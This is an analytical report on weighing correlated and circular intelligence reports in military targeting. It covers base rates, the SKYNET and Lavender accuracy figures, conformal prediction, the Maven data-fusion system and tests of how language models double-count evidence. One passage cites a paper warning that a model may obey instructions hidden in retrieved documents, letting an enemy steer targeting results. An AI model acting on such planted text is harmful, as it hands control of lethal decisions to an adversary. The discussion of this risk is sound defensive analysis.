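At a correlation of 0.5, five estimates are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67 independent ones, and their average is typically off by about 15 people. As the number of estimates grows, the equivalent number of independent ones approaches 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2. A thousand analysts with the same images would therefore be equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low".

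The formula is useful for deciding what evidence the next person should examine. A sixth analyst with the same images raises the total from 1.67 to 1.71. Someone who estimates the number of residents equally well from unrelated evidence, such as water use, raises it to 2.67.

It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with equal variance, and that every pair of errors is correlated to the same degree. Staff also need to know r, which requires a set of past estimates that they have checked against the facts.

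The formula is still not a general discount for yes-or-no reports. In the warehouse example, an even chance of copying produces a correlation of 0.5, so the formula would count the two reports as 1.33 independent ones. Raising the likelihood ratio of 6 to the power of 1.33 gives 10.9, and a probability of 55%, whereas the exact answer was 49%.

No single correction would fix this, because the value of two yes-or-no reports depends on their content. The two positive reports are worth 1.21 independent ones. If the informant and the ally had both looked at the warehouse and reported nothing, that would have been worth 1.38 at the same correlation. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) found a similar gap in a model where three yes-or-no reports from one source agree. At a correlation of 0.3, the three were worth 1.70 independent reports, where the formula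 gives 1.88. At 0.6, they were worth 1.27, where it gives 1.36. In both examples, staff who used the formula on agreeing positive reports would be overconfident.

### What the formal remedies need

The most informative remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each item has a table of its probabilities given the items that point to it. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado illustrate it with two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both predict a storm. The prior probability of a storm is 50%, and a weather forecast is right 80% of the time. The published results fit friends who each pass on a forecast correctly 80% of the time. One friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 76% if both heard the same forecast, and to 82% if they heard separate forecasts.

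Even when both friends heard the same forecast, the second adds some evidence, because his agreement makes it less likely that the first misheard. But even if a hundred friends repeated that forecast, the probability could never exceed 80%, because the forecast itself is only 80% accurate. Similarly, two image analysts who examine the same photograph can catch each other's mistakes but can't correct errors in the photograph itself.

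To draw such a network for the warehouse, staff would have to know who told whom, or at least assign a probability to it, as the example did with the ally. They would also have to fill in the network's probability tables. A report that depends on three yes-or-no inputs needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and few informants have a long enough record to estimate even two. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent a claim that returns to the service that first issued it.

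Pilditch and colleagues argue that the method has a deeper limit when someone else combines the reports. Alex and Jessie now talk only to Danny, and the reader hears only Danny's conclusion. Danny has a 70% chance of repeating what his friends say when they agree, and chooses at random when they don't. His prediction of a storm then raises its probability to about 57%, whether his friends shared a forecast or not. The two cases match exactly only because of the numbers chosen. If Danny predicted a storm only when both friends did, the answers would be 76% and 82%, as before. But in either case the modeller has to specify how Danny combines what he hears, and the network cannot work out how he should. A minister who reads a one-paragraph summary likewise needs to know how the officer who wrote it combined the reports.

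When nobody knows the correlation, engineers use a method called covariance intersection to combine numerical estimates such as positions. It works with precision, which is 1 divided by the error variance. For independent estimates the two precisions simply add up. Covariance intersection instead divides a total weight of one between them:

combined precision = w × precision of A + (1 − w) × precision of B

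The user picks the weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes the combined error smallest. Suppose one sensor typically misses a truck's position by 10 metres north to south and 40 metres east to west, and another sensor does the reverse. With equal weights, the combined position has a typical error of about 14 metres in each direction. Treating the sensors as independent would give just under 10 metres, which might be wrong. The 14-metre figure does not understate the typical error, however correlated the sensors' errors are, provided that neither sensor's stated error was too small. An untested sensor may not meet that condition.

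The cautious rule does a similar job for belief functions, which let an analyst leave part of a judgement uncommitted. Suppose the informant's tip justifies a belief of 0.5 that the warehouse holds ammunition and leaves the other 0.5 undecided. The ally's report justifies the same. Dempster's rule, the standard way of combining them, multiplies the undecided parts, so 0.25 stays undecided and belief in ammunition rises to 0.75. *Combining Bodies of Dependent Information* (Hummel and Manevitz, 1987) points out that this theory assumes the sources have independent information, and proposes adding a measure of how dependent they are. The cautious rule needs no such measure. In a case as simple as this one, it keeps the stronger of the two beliefs, so belief in ammunition stays at 0.5. It still requires a defensible figure for how much each report leaves undecided, and an analyst may have little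 to base that on.

Covariance intersection and the cautious rule both usefully leave a report unchanged when it is combined with an exact copy of itself. The drawback is that they also count two equally strong reports in favour of the same claim as one, even when the reports are independent.

### Discounting too much

A headquarters that has been misled by circular reporting may decide to count all agreeing reports as one. If the informant, the ally and the policeman had separate sources, that rule gives 40% when the correct answer is 96%.

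Shao and colleagues calculated how much error such a rule can cause. In their model, two sources send three reports each, every report is right 65% of the time, and the rule uses only the earliest report from each source. When the reports copy their source exactly, the rule gives the correct probability. When they err independently, its answers are off by about 21 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error), and at a correlation of 0.3 by about 15. The two language models that followed the rule most closely gave worse answers on independent reports than they had without it.

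Over-discounting is not necessarily safe in targeting, because it weakens evidence against a strike as well as evidence for one. Suppose the commander puts the probability that a building holds ammunition at 80%, and three residents then say it is a flour store. Each statement is four times as likely if the building is a flour store as it is if the building holds ammunition. An officer who dismisses the statements as one rumour divides the odds of 4 to 1 by 4 and gets 50%. If each resident has been inside on a different day, the officer should divide by 4 three times, which leaves about 6%. Neighbours tend to tell similar stories partly because they talk to one another and partly because they can all see the building.

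*Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) proves that dependent reports can support a claim more than independent ones when some of the reports are missing or when they contradict each other. An earlier paper, *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018), gives a numerical example. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In the dependent version, Bailey sees Campbell's report before she writes her own. The example assumes that this halves her error rate to 10% if Campbell is right and doubles it to 40% if he is wrong.

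| What the reader knows | Bailey saw Campbell's report | Bailey worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell's report unknown | 84% | 80% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell reports none | 60% | 50% |
| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |

The middle row is surprising. If there was sabotage, the probability that Campbell missed it (20%) and Bailey got it right in spite of him (60%) is 12%. If there was none, the probability that Campbell was right (80%) and Bailey went wrong despite seeing his correct answer (10%) is 8%. Odds of 12 to 8 give a 60% probability of sabotage. Bailey knew what Campbell thought and still disagreed, so she probably had a good reason. If they had worked separately, the two reports would have cancelled out.

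The advantage depends on the assumed error rates. If Bailey usually deferred to Campbell without looking at the wreckage, her agreement would add almost no evidence. The example also assumes that a correct report from Campbell helps her, and the 200 people the researchers questioned did not clearly share that assumption. Their mean estimate of her error rate when Campbell was correct was about 21%, no better than if she worked alone, although the median was 15%.

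In the warehouse case, the image analyst knew about the informant's tip. If he had examined the trucks and still called them flour deliveries, his report would probably deserve more weight than the same report from an analyst who didn't know about the tip. To weigh such a report, staff need to know what the analyst had read beforehand and whether he examined the images himself.

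## Few examples, rare targets and missing observations

An analyst who correctly allows for shared origins still needs error rates for the calculation. Staff often have only a handful of cases from which to measure these rates, and analysts can misinterpret even an accurate rate when true targets are very rare.

### Rare targets

Suppose software searches the records of 100,000 people, 100 of whom belong to an armed group. It flags 90% of the members, which is 90 people. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 people. Only 90 of the 1,089 people flagged, about 8%, are members.

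A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, compared with 6 for the informant's tip about the warehouse, but the prior odds are only 1 to 999. If the same software searched a camp of 1,000 people, 100 of them members, it would flag 90 members and nine non-members, so 91% of its flags would be correct.

The software gives the right answer for 98,991 of the 100,000 people, so its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.9% accurate.

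If the software found all 100 members, the share of correct flags would rise only from 8% to 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share even further, to 89%, because it would leave only 81 members and about ten other people flagged. But this works only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. Another program that uses the same phone records will tend to flag the same wrong people.

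### SKYNET

In 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani phone records for people carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They described the work in a set of slides, *SKYNET*, which the news site The Intercept published in 2015.

The analysts had seven pairs of phone and SIM identifiers that they linked to known couriers, and they wanted to find phones used in similar ways among about 55 million identifiers seen in Pakistan. They calculated 80 features from each phone's calls and movements and used them in a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on six of the pairs and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 randomly chosen phones, repeating this with each pair in turn. When they set the cut-off so that the software missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones.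 They then added training examples from earlier NSA reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

Even these low rates produce many false alarms. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18% of 55 million is about 99,000 false alarms. At 0.008% there would still be 4,400. The number of couriers is not public. If there were 1,000, which is probably an overestimate, the software would find 500 of them, and about 0.5% of its flags would be right at the higher false-alarm rate and 10% at the lower one.

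The analysts looked at the highest scores first. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the top 500 phones, whereas a random choice of 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, though they called the results preliminary. The overlap shows that the software's scores matched the NSA's earlier suspicions, which is weaker than showing that it found couriers. Some of the overlap may be circular, because the extra training examples came from the NSA's own reports and the slides don't show whether the analysts left those phones out of the count.

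Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the analysts thought the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. A reporter who covers militants travels where they are and talks to people who know them, so his phone records could easily resemble a courier's.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, is quoted in Boing Boing (2016) as saying that true terrorists are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate will misidentify many people. He also said the model will overlook terrorists who differ statistically from those in its training data. But he called random forests a good algorithm in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*

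The slides describe a search for phones worth investigating and contain no strike orders, so they don't support some press reports suggesting that SKYNET might have killed thousands of innocent people. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that analysts and commanders used such results alongside other intelligence, but says nobody can know without more openness about the drone programme.

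A list on which 10% of the names are right would be an excellent source of leads. If one phone in 55,000 belongs to a courier, an analyst who checks phones at random will almost never find one, whereas one in ten names on the list would be a courier's. The same list would be an appalling basis for strikes. It therefore matters most what happened between the flag and any later decision, especially whether analysts looked for evidence outside the phone records.

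### Few test cases

SKYNET's error rates also came from very few cases. With seven known pairs, a 50% miss rate means the software missed three or four. If it found four of seven, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 90%. The false-alarm rate of 0.008% amounts to eight phones out of 100,000.

A perfect test result can mislead in the same way. Suppose a vehicle detector makes no errors in 60 trials. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run is:

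(1 − p)⁶⁰

At an error rate of 1%, a clean run would happen 55% of the time. The conventional 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the probability of a clean run falls to 5%, which here is 4.9%. For n clean trials, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The test result is consistent with a detector that never makes a mistake and with one that makes a mistake in about one of every 20 trials.

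| Clean trials on non-targets | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | False flags this would allow among 99,900 non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 4,900 |
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

In the search of 100,000 people, half of the flags would be right if the false-alarm rate were 0.09%. To show that the rate was no higher than this, testers would need to test the system on about 3,300 non-members without a single false alarm. Rare targets therefore require much larger tests and make it harder to find enough true cases to test detection.

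For very small samples, 3/n is too crude and staff should use the exact formula. Staff checked five ordinary warehouses and found that the informant had not reported any of them, but his false-report rate could still be as high as 45%. If he also reports 60% of the real stores, his likelihood ratio could be as low as 1.3.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sixty frames of one lorry, filmed within a minute, are closer to a single trial than to 60. The bound also doesn't hold if testers run the detector on 200 images, fix whatever went wrong and count only the last 60.

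### The 90% figure for Lavender

The best-known accuracy figure in AI-assisted targeting is the 90% that journalists reported for Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender*, his investigation for +972 Magazine. They told him that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had selected. They found that 90% belonged to Hamas, and the army then authorised Lavender's general use. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

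The staff sampled people whom the system had already selected, so the 90% is the share of its flags that were right. That figure already reflects the base rate, so applying the earlier calculation to it and concluding that only 8% were militants would count the base rate twice. If the 90% held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700, or roughly 0.16% of the residents who were not militants in Gaza's population of 2.3 million. This is close to SKYNET's false-alarm rate of 0.18%. But militants make up a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of Pakistan's phone users, so similar false-alarm rates can leave 90% of flags correct in Gaza and fewer than 1% correct in Pakistan.

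The size of the sample matters less than who decided which flags were right, and from what evidence. If staff checked 300 people and confirmed 270, random variation would leave a range of about 86% to 93% for the share of correct flags. The labels came from intelligence staff, and Abraham doesn't report what they consulted. If they used the same intercepted calls as the software, they could easily repeat its mistakes.

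The reviewers also needed a definition of a Hamas operative. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data scientists training Lavender, said they used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the reviewers used the same loose definition, they would have counted civil defence workers as correct results. Suppose 30 of the 270 people they confirmed were such workers. The system would then have been right about militants 80% of the time, but the review would still have put its accuracy at 90%. In any case, belonging to a suspect group is not enough to make someone a lawful target, as Just Security points out in its discussion of SKYNET.

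The figure also applies only to the cut-off score in use when staff drew the sample. B., a senior officer quoted by Abraham, said that the cut-off changed constantly and that the military attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. Suppose 20,000 people were above the original cut-off and 90% of them were militants. If a lower cut-off added 17,000 people, 60% of them militants, the share of militants on the whole list would fall to 76%. Staff would not detect the drop without a new sample. Similarly, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that the advertised success rates of systems that continue to learn can mislead because the rates change with the incoming data.

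Even if the 90% figure were correct, no one could tell from it how many militants the system missed, whether a marked man was at home, or who was with him. The figure could also go out of date within weeks. B. said most of the errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The remaining human check, reportedly about 20 seconds to confirm that the target was male, would not have caught such an error.

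The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). In a longer statement (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026), it maintains that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives and that an entry can't be the only basis for targeting someone. Under the military's rules, an analyst must identify each target and an authorised officer must approve it. The statement gives no accuracy figure.

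The IDF describes its regulations, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war, and an army under pressure can depart from its rules. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether officers could treat the output as sufficient. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded in 2024 that outsiders could not fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Little seems to have changed, as the AI Incident Database's *Unit 8200* still lists both the accuracy of these systems and the extent of human oversight as disputed. The 90% figure therefore still rests on anonymous officers' accounts of an internal review whose data and labels are not public.

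The IDF also says in its statement that Lavender organises intelligence the military already has and does not generate any that an analyst couldn't otherwise obtain. If so, an entry adds no information for an analyst who has read the underlying reports.

### When nobody sees civilians

Before a strike on the warehouse, staff might record that they saw no civilians. The value of that observation depends on how likely they were to see civilians if any were there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a family is sheltering inside, and staff check once with a drone. To keep the calculation simple, assume the check never produces a false sighting.

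If the drone would detect the family 30% of the time, it would miss them 70% of the time. An empty building always produces the same result, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 1:

odds of 1 to 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 to 1, or 41%

With a detection rate of 90%, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability falls to 9%, though the file might contain the same three words in both cases.

Looking again helps if each look has a new, independent chance of finding the family. If each chance is 30%, the probability that the family is inside falls to 33% after two looks that find no one, and it takes seven to get below 9%. But looks from the same position are rarely independent. Suppose the drone can see only a third of the rooms and detects people in those rooms 90% of the time. Its chance of finding the family in one look is still 30%, but if they stay in the other rooms, the drone will miss them every time.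 A second look that finds no one lowers the probability only from 41% to 40%, and after a hundred such looks it will still be 40%. A view from the other side of the building would help far more than another hour of the same video.

Staff can estimate the detection rate by flying the drone over buildings they know are occupied, at the same height and time of day. A rate measured on people walking in a street at noon won't apply to people asleep under a roof.

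Often nobody has checked whether civilians are present, and software may display the blank field in a planning database as zero. A field left blank for this reason has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a prior probability of 50% should stay at 50%. The file should distinguish "searched and found nobody" from "not searched", and record where the camera was and how long the observation lasted.

These gaps are unlikely to be evenly spread. Just Security argues that the resources used to identify targets far exceed those used to verify that people are civilians. A force that spends weeks looking for signs of ammunition and ten minutes looking for signs of a family will have more evidence of ammunition, even if both are there.

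### Unfamiliar conditions

A recognition model learns from labelled examples and classifies new images by how closely they resemble those examples. It typically divides a total probability of 100% among the categories it knows. If those are "military lorry", "civilian lorry" and "bus", the model has to classify a fire engine as one of them. It may even give that category a high probability, because the probability reflects how well the category fits compared with the other two, not whether it fits well.

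A model can also recognise an object but misjudge what it indicates because circumstances have changed. Suppose developers train a model on a peaceful district, where vehicles that make deliveries after midnight are usually military. A curfew on daytime traffic in the warehouse's town then leads bakers to deliver at night. The images are clear and the model recognises every lorry, but it wrongly concludes that the warehouse is in military use.

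The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* says that it is hard to make training and test data representative of what a system will encounter, and that opponents' unpredictable and deceptive behavior can quickly make the data obsolete. Viveros Álvarez gives the example of fighters misusing one ambulance or school bus, after which a system might treat all ambulances or school buses as legitimate targets. Ordinary testing won't reveal this kind of failure if the test images come from the same collection as the training images.

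Developers can add an out-of-distribution warning, which flags inputs that are unlike the training data. One method warns when the model's top probability is low. Another warns when the image is far from the training examples in the model's internal representation. Developers choose the threshold for either method, for example one at which 5% of familiar images set off a warning.

They can measure that 5% because they have plenty of familiar images, but they can measure the detection rate only for the unfamiliar conditions they thought to include. Suppose one image in five comes from unfamiliar conditions, and the warning detects 70% of these. If there is no warning, the probability that the conditions are unfamiliar falls from 20% to 7%. If the warning detects only 10%, as might happen with bakers' lorries that look just like the army's, the probability is still 19%. The absence of a warning,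 like the absence of visible civilians, is weak evidence when the chance of detection is low.

When there is a warning, staff should treat the model's answer as unknown and look for other evidence. But the model can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

### What conformal prediction can promise

Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose developers have 99 labelled images that they did not use in training, and want the sets to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time. For each image, they note the probability that the model gave to the correct label. They rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which might be 0.20. In general, with n images and a permitted error rate of a, they take the probability in position (n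 + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up.

For a new image, the software lists every label that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives "military lorry" 55%, "civilian lorry" 40% and "bus" 5%, the list contains both kinds of lorry. A commander who sees both labels knows that the model can't distinguish between them, which a screen showing only the top label would hide.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. But the new image and the 99 calibration images must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Images from another season or town may not meet that condition, and images staged by an enemy almost certainly won't. The method does not detect the change by itself, so the screen can keep showing "90%" when the guarantee no longer holds.

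Even under the right conditions, the 90% is an average over all images. If 20 in every 1,000 vehicles are ambulances, the sets could omit the correct label for every ambulance and still include the correct label for 98% of vehicles.

The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets taken together, so the sets containing only "military lorry" can be correct much less often. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lorries are military. The software labels all 100 only as military, but it also gives that label to 900 civilian lorries. It labels the other 9,000 correctly. The sets are right for 9,100 of the 10,000 lorries, or 91%, which satisfies the guarantee. But of the 1,000 lorries labelled only as military, just 100, or 10%, are military. A commander deciding whether to attack one of those 1,000 needs the 10% figure, and conformal prediction does not supply it.

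Developers can obtain a separate guarantee for ambulances by calibrating on ambulances alone, if they have enough examples. With n examples, the highest level they can guarantee while still excluding any label is n / (n + 1). Twenty ambulances allow about 95%, and seven known couriers would have allowed 87.5%. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 examples of the category. With fewer, the set can meet that guarantee only by including every label, which makes it useless for choosing a target.

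Some versions of the method can handle changing conditions, but they need information that targeting staff often lack. One reweights the calibration images to match the new conditions. It requires a good estimate of how the two differ and assumes that the same image still means the same thing, so it would not help with the bakers' lorries. Another adjusts the size of the sets as correct answers arrive, so someone must promptly find out what each vehicle or building was, which after a strike requires searching the rubble.

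## How AI systems combine reports

Commanders rarely see the output of a single detector on its own. Systems now in service combine detections, informants' reports, intercepted calls and map entries into one picture, and each step of combining them can remove information a reader needs to weigh the evidence. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir produces for the US military.

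### What is public about Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a description of the current system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Stanley said it combines information from radar, satellites, drones and electronic communications into a common picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike a target, and proposes how to attack. He said it did the work of eight or nine separate systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's AI chief put the number at "six, eight, ten". Because Stanley was speaking at a supplier's event, his account is good evidence of what the software is meant to do but poor evidence of how well it works.

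*How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (GZERO Media, 2026) cites Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven. She says more than 179 data feeds flow into the system, which could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. GZERO and Klare both name Anthropic's Claude as one of those models. Klare dates its addition to late 2024 and says commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. By May 2026 the US military could no longer use Anthropic's services because the company had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI and others had been recruited to replace it. Neither account makes clear which model now does which job.

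In 2024, the press reported that Maven recognised objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for soldiers. Those figures are for an older version of the software, and Klare's account gives no newer ones. Current figures would still measure only object recognition, and a system that identifies every lorry correctly can still count one informant's claim three times.

### What can disappear between the feeds and the summary

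None of these accounts explains how Maven stores a report's grade, date or origin. Any system of this kind can lose information in the ways described here, but nobody has shown publicly that Maven does.

Feeds arrive in different formats. An informant's report has a grade, a drone image has a time and a camera angle, and a map entry may have none of these. To show them together, the software converts them into a common record, perhaps a place, a type of object and a time, and drops whatever has no field in that record. The recorded time may be when the report arrived rather than when the observation was made. Several feeds may carry the same allied report, so the number of feeds is a poor guide to the number of sources. Staff who had to open eight separate systems knew which one a claim came from, but the combined record may not show this.

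At the detection step, software reduces an image to a label and a score, and may discard a second label that scored almost as high. Even a correct detection can be weak evidence that something is a target, since a vehicle near a raid may be carrying civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book to describe the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven correctly detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

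The system then has to decide which reports concern the same object. Suppose the informant spoke of "the warehouse behind the mill", two buildings fit that description, and the software attaches his tip to one of them with a 70% chance of being right. If the match is right, the tip raises the probability of ammunition from 10% to 40%, as before. If it is wrong, the probability stays at roughly 10%. The answer should therefore be:

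0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

Once the record treats the match as settled, the commander sees 40%, and later reports get attached to the same building.

Software usually joins reports that agree on place, time and type of object. This favours copies, because a copy matches the original more closely than any other report does. A building can therefore collect several supporting reports that all come from one source. The software may also separate out reports that disagree. If a building is recorded as an ammunition store and a baker says it is a flour store, the software may file his report as a separate object because the types don't match, and nobody reviewing the building's existing record will see it.

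Ranking can hide how doubtful a target is. Suppose the software multiplies a target's importance by the probability that the identification is right. A suspected command post with an importance of 10 and a probability of 40% scores 4.0, while a confirmed radar with an importance of 4 and a probability of 95% scores 3.8. The command post ranks first, although it is more likely to be something else. It may then get more camera coverage and more reports, which will make it look better supported than buildings nobody was told to watch.

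Finally, a language model may condense the file into a sentence such as "Multiple sources report munitions at the site." This is accurate as a count of reports, but it omits that the ally may have been repeating the informant, that the last sighting was in March, and that the baker disagreed.

Newer systems may also choose what to read. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical maritime system that looks for gaps in its own picture and uses them to decide which platforms to query. If the system doesn't recognise a gap, the gap stays open and nothing alerts the commander to it. The paper also warns that a model may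 treat instructions hidden in retrieved text as commands. An enemy who can get a document into the files could use this to influence the result directly.

### Testing whether language models double count

Even if the language model receives the origin of each report, it still has to weigh the reports correctly. Shao and colleagues tested this with the artificial cases mentioned earlier, in which two sources each send three yes-or-no reports.

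They built the dependence in two stages so that they could calculate the right answer. Each source first forms a view, which may be wrong. It then gives three reports of that view, each with a further chance of error. They adjusted the two error rates together to vary the correlation between one source's reports from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (exact copies), while keeping every report 65% reliable.

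At a correlation of 0.3, a source's view is right 74.9% of the time, and each report passes it on correctly 80.1% of the time. Three reports of "yes" can arise because the source thought "yes" and every report was faithful, or because it thought "no" and every report reversed it. The probability of three such reports is:

- if the claim is true: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387
- if the claim is false: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

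The three reports together have a likelihood ratio of 0.387 divided by 0.135, or 2.87. The other source is independent, so if it also reports "yes" three times, the two ratios multiply to 8.2, which raises a prior of 50% to 89%. The researchers repeated this calculation for all 64 possible patterns of six reports. When all six reports are "yes" and the prior is 50%, the three ways of counting compare as follows.

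| Correlation between one source's reports | Exact probability | Counting each source once | Counting every report as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 78% | 98% |
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 98% |

Except in the last row, counting each source once throws away evidence.

The researchers gave 2,976 cases to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt included the prior, the error rates, the correlation and which reports shared a source. Each model saw every case in four versions. The first listed the reports, and the second grouped them by source. The third included an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. The fourth added a note that copies and rewordings add nothing new, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that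 the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting.

The next table gives each model's typical error in percentage points, first with the plain list and then with the instruction to count each source once.

| Model | Reports that err separately | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | under 1 → 21 | under 1 → under 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | under 1 → 21 | under 1 → under 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12 → 21 | 18 → 3 |
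| GPT-6 Luna | 28 → 25 | no clear change |

Opus and Sol's answers were almost exactly right before they were given a rule for counting the reports. They then followed the rule in all 744 cases where the reports' errors were independent, so their answers included the rule's full error.

Haiku double counted, giving three exact copies of a report the weight of about 2.9 independent reports when the correct weight was 1. The instruction largely corrected this. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave the copies weights of 3.4 and 5.5, respectively.

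Luna erred differently, repeating the prior in more than half of its answers to the plain list, as though it had received no reports. The instruction made it do this less often, which improved its answers to the separately erring reports even though it hardly ever followed the rule. Its answer matched the rule's in 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer happened to equal the prior.

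A developer who checked only whether each model obeyed the instruction would therefore have chosen to use it for Opus and Sol, the models it harmed most. Developers need to compare each model's answers with the correct ones, both with and without the instruction. The note about copies was much safer. It made almost no difference to models that were already right, but it also helped Haiku little when the reports were exact copies. Grouping the reports by source changed little on average.

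Some of the differences between the models may come from their settings. The researchers ran Opus and Sol with a low level of reasoning and switched off separate reasoning in Haiku and Luna. In a smaller follow-up, when they told the models to answer without showing any working, Haiku's exactly correct answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Software that prompts a model for only a score may therefore get a less accurate one.

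### Plausible errors, labels and repetition

In the cases above, the model had no prior expectations about the claim. A model reading a targeting file often has expectations from its training, such as what covered lorries at night usually mean. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, examined how such expectations affect the use of outside evidence. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models, using arithmetic, logic and science problems.

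For each arithmetic problem, researchers first found the wrong answer that a model gave most often by itself. They then presented either that answer or a similar wrong one as if it came from a user or a calculator, and compared the model's responses. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two large Llama models accepted their usual mistakes 99% of the time and the other wrong answers 63% to 66% of the time.

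It is reasonable for the models to accept plausible claims more readily than implausible ones. This becomes dangerous when the outside source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, because a claim's plausibility then offers no protection against those mistakes. The models also gave their own earlier judgement too little weight once outside evidence arrived. On a scale where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule requires, the weights for the nine models tested on arithmetic ranged from 0.20 to 0.65.

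All nine models also accepted a wrong answer more often when the prompt presented it as a tool's output than when a user stated it. Within a user's message, "my calculator showed" was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is", by a median of about 18 percentage points. The models saw only the text, so anyone able to write "sensor confirmed" into a report could claim the extra trust. Kawada and Kellis propose proving where a message came from with a cryptographic tag that software checks outside the text. Such a tag can prove that a report came from the ally's system, but not that the ally had its own informant.

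The models largely discounted exact repeats of a message. A different message supporting the same answer changed their assessments less than the first one had, although under Bayes' rule both should get full weight if they are independent. The models also tended to give later messages more weight, so a model's assessment may depend on the order in which the software loads the reports.

Haiku and the two older open models seem to have handled repetition worse, since they overcounted copies even though the prompt gave the correlation as 1. Those copies had their own report numbers, and some were worded differently, as an ally's version of an informant's claim might be. Word-for-word repeats may be easier to recognise.

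A model may rely on a report that it would reject if asked to check it separately. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles for which a proposed answer is easy to check, and supplied answers that broke the rules. All twelve adopted these answers at least 93% of the time. When asked only to judge the same answers, with room to work, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of them. Qwen3 32B rejected all of them, even though it had used them all. A developer therefore can't assume that asking a model to vet a report will keep a rejected report out of the model's summary. The surrounding software has to remove or mark it.

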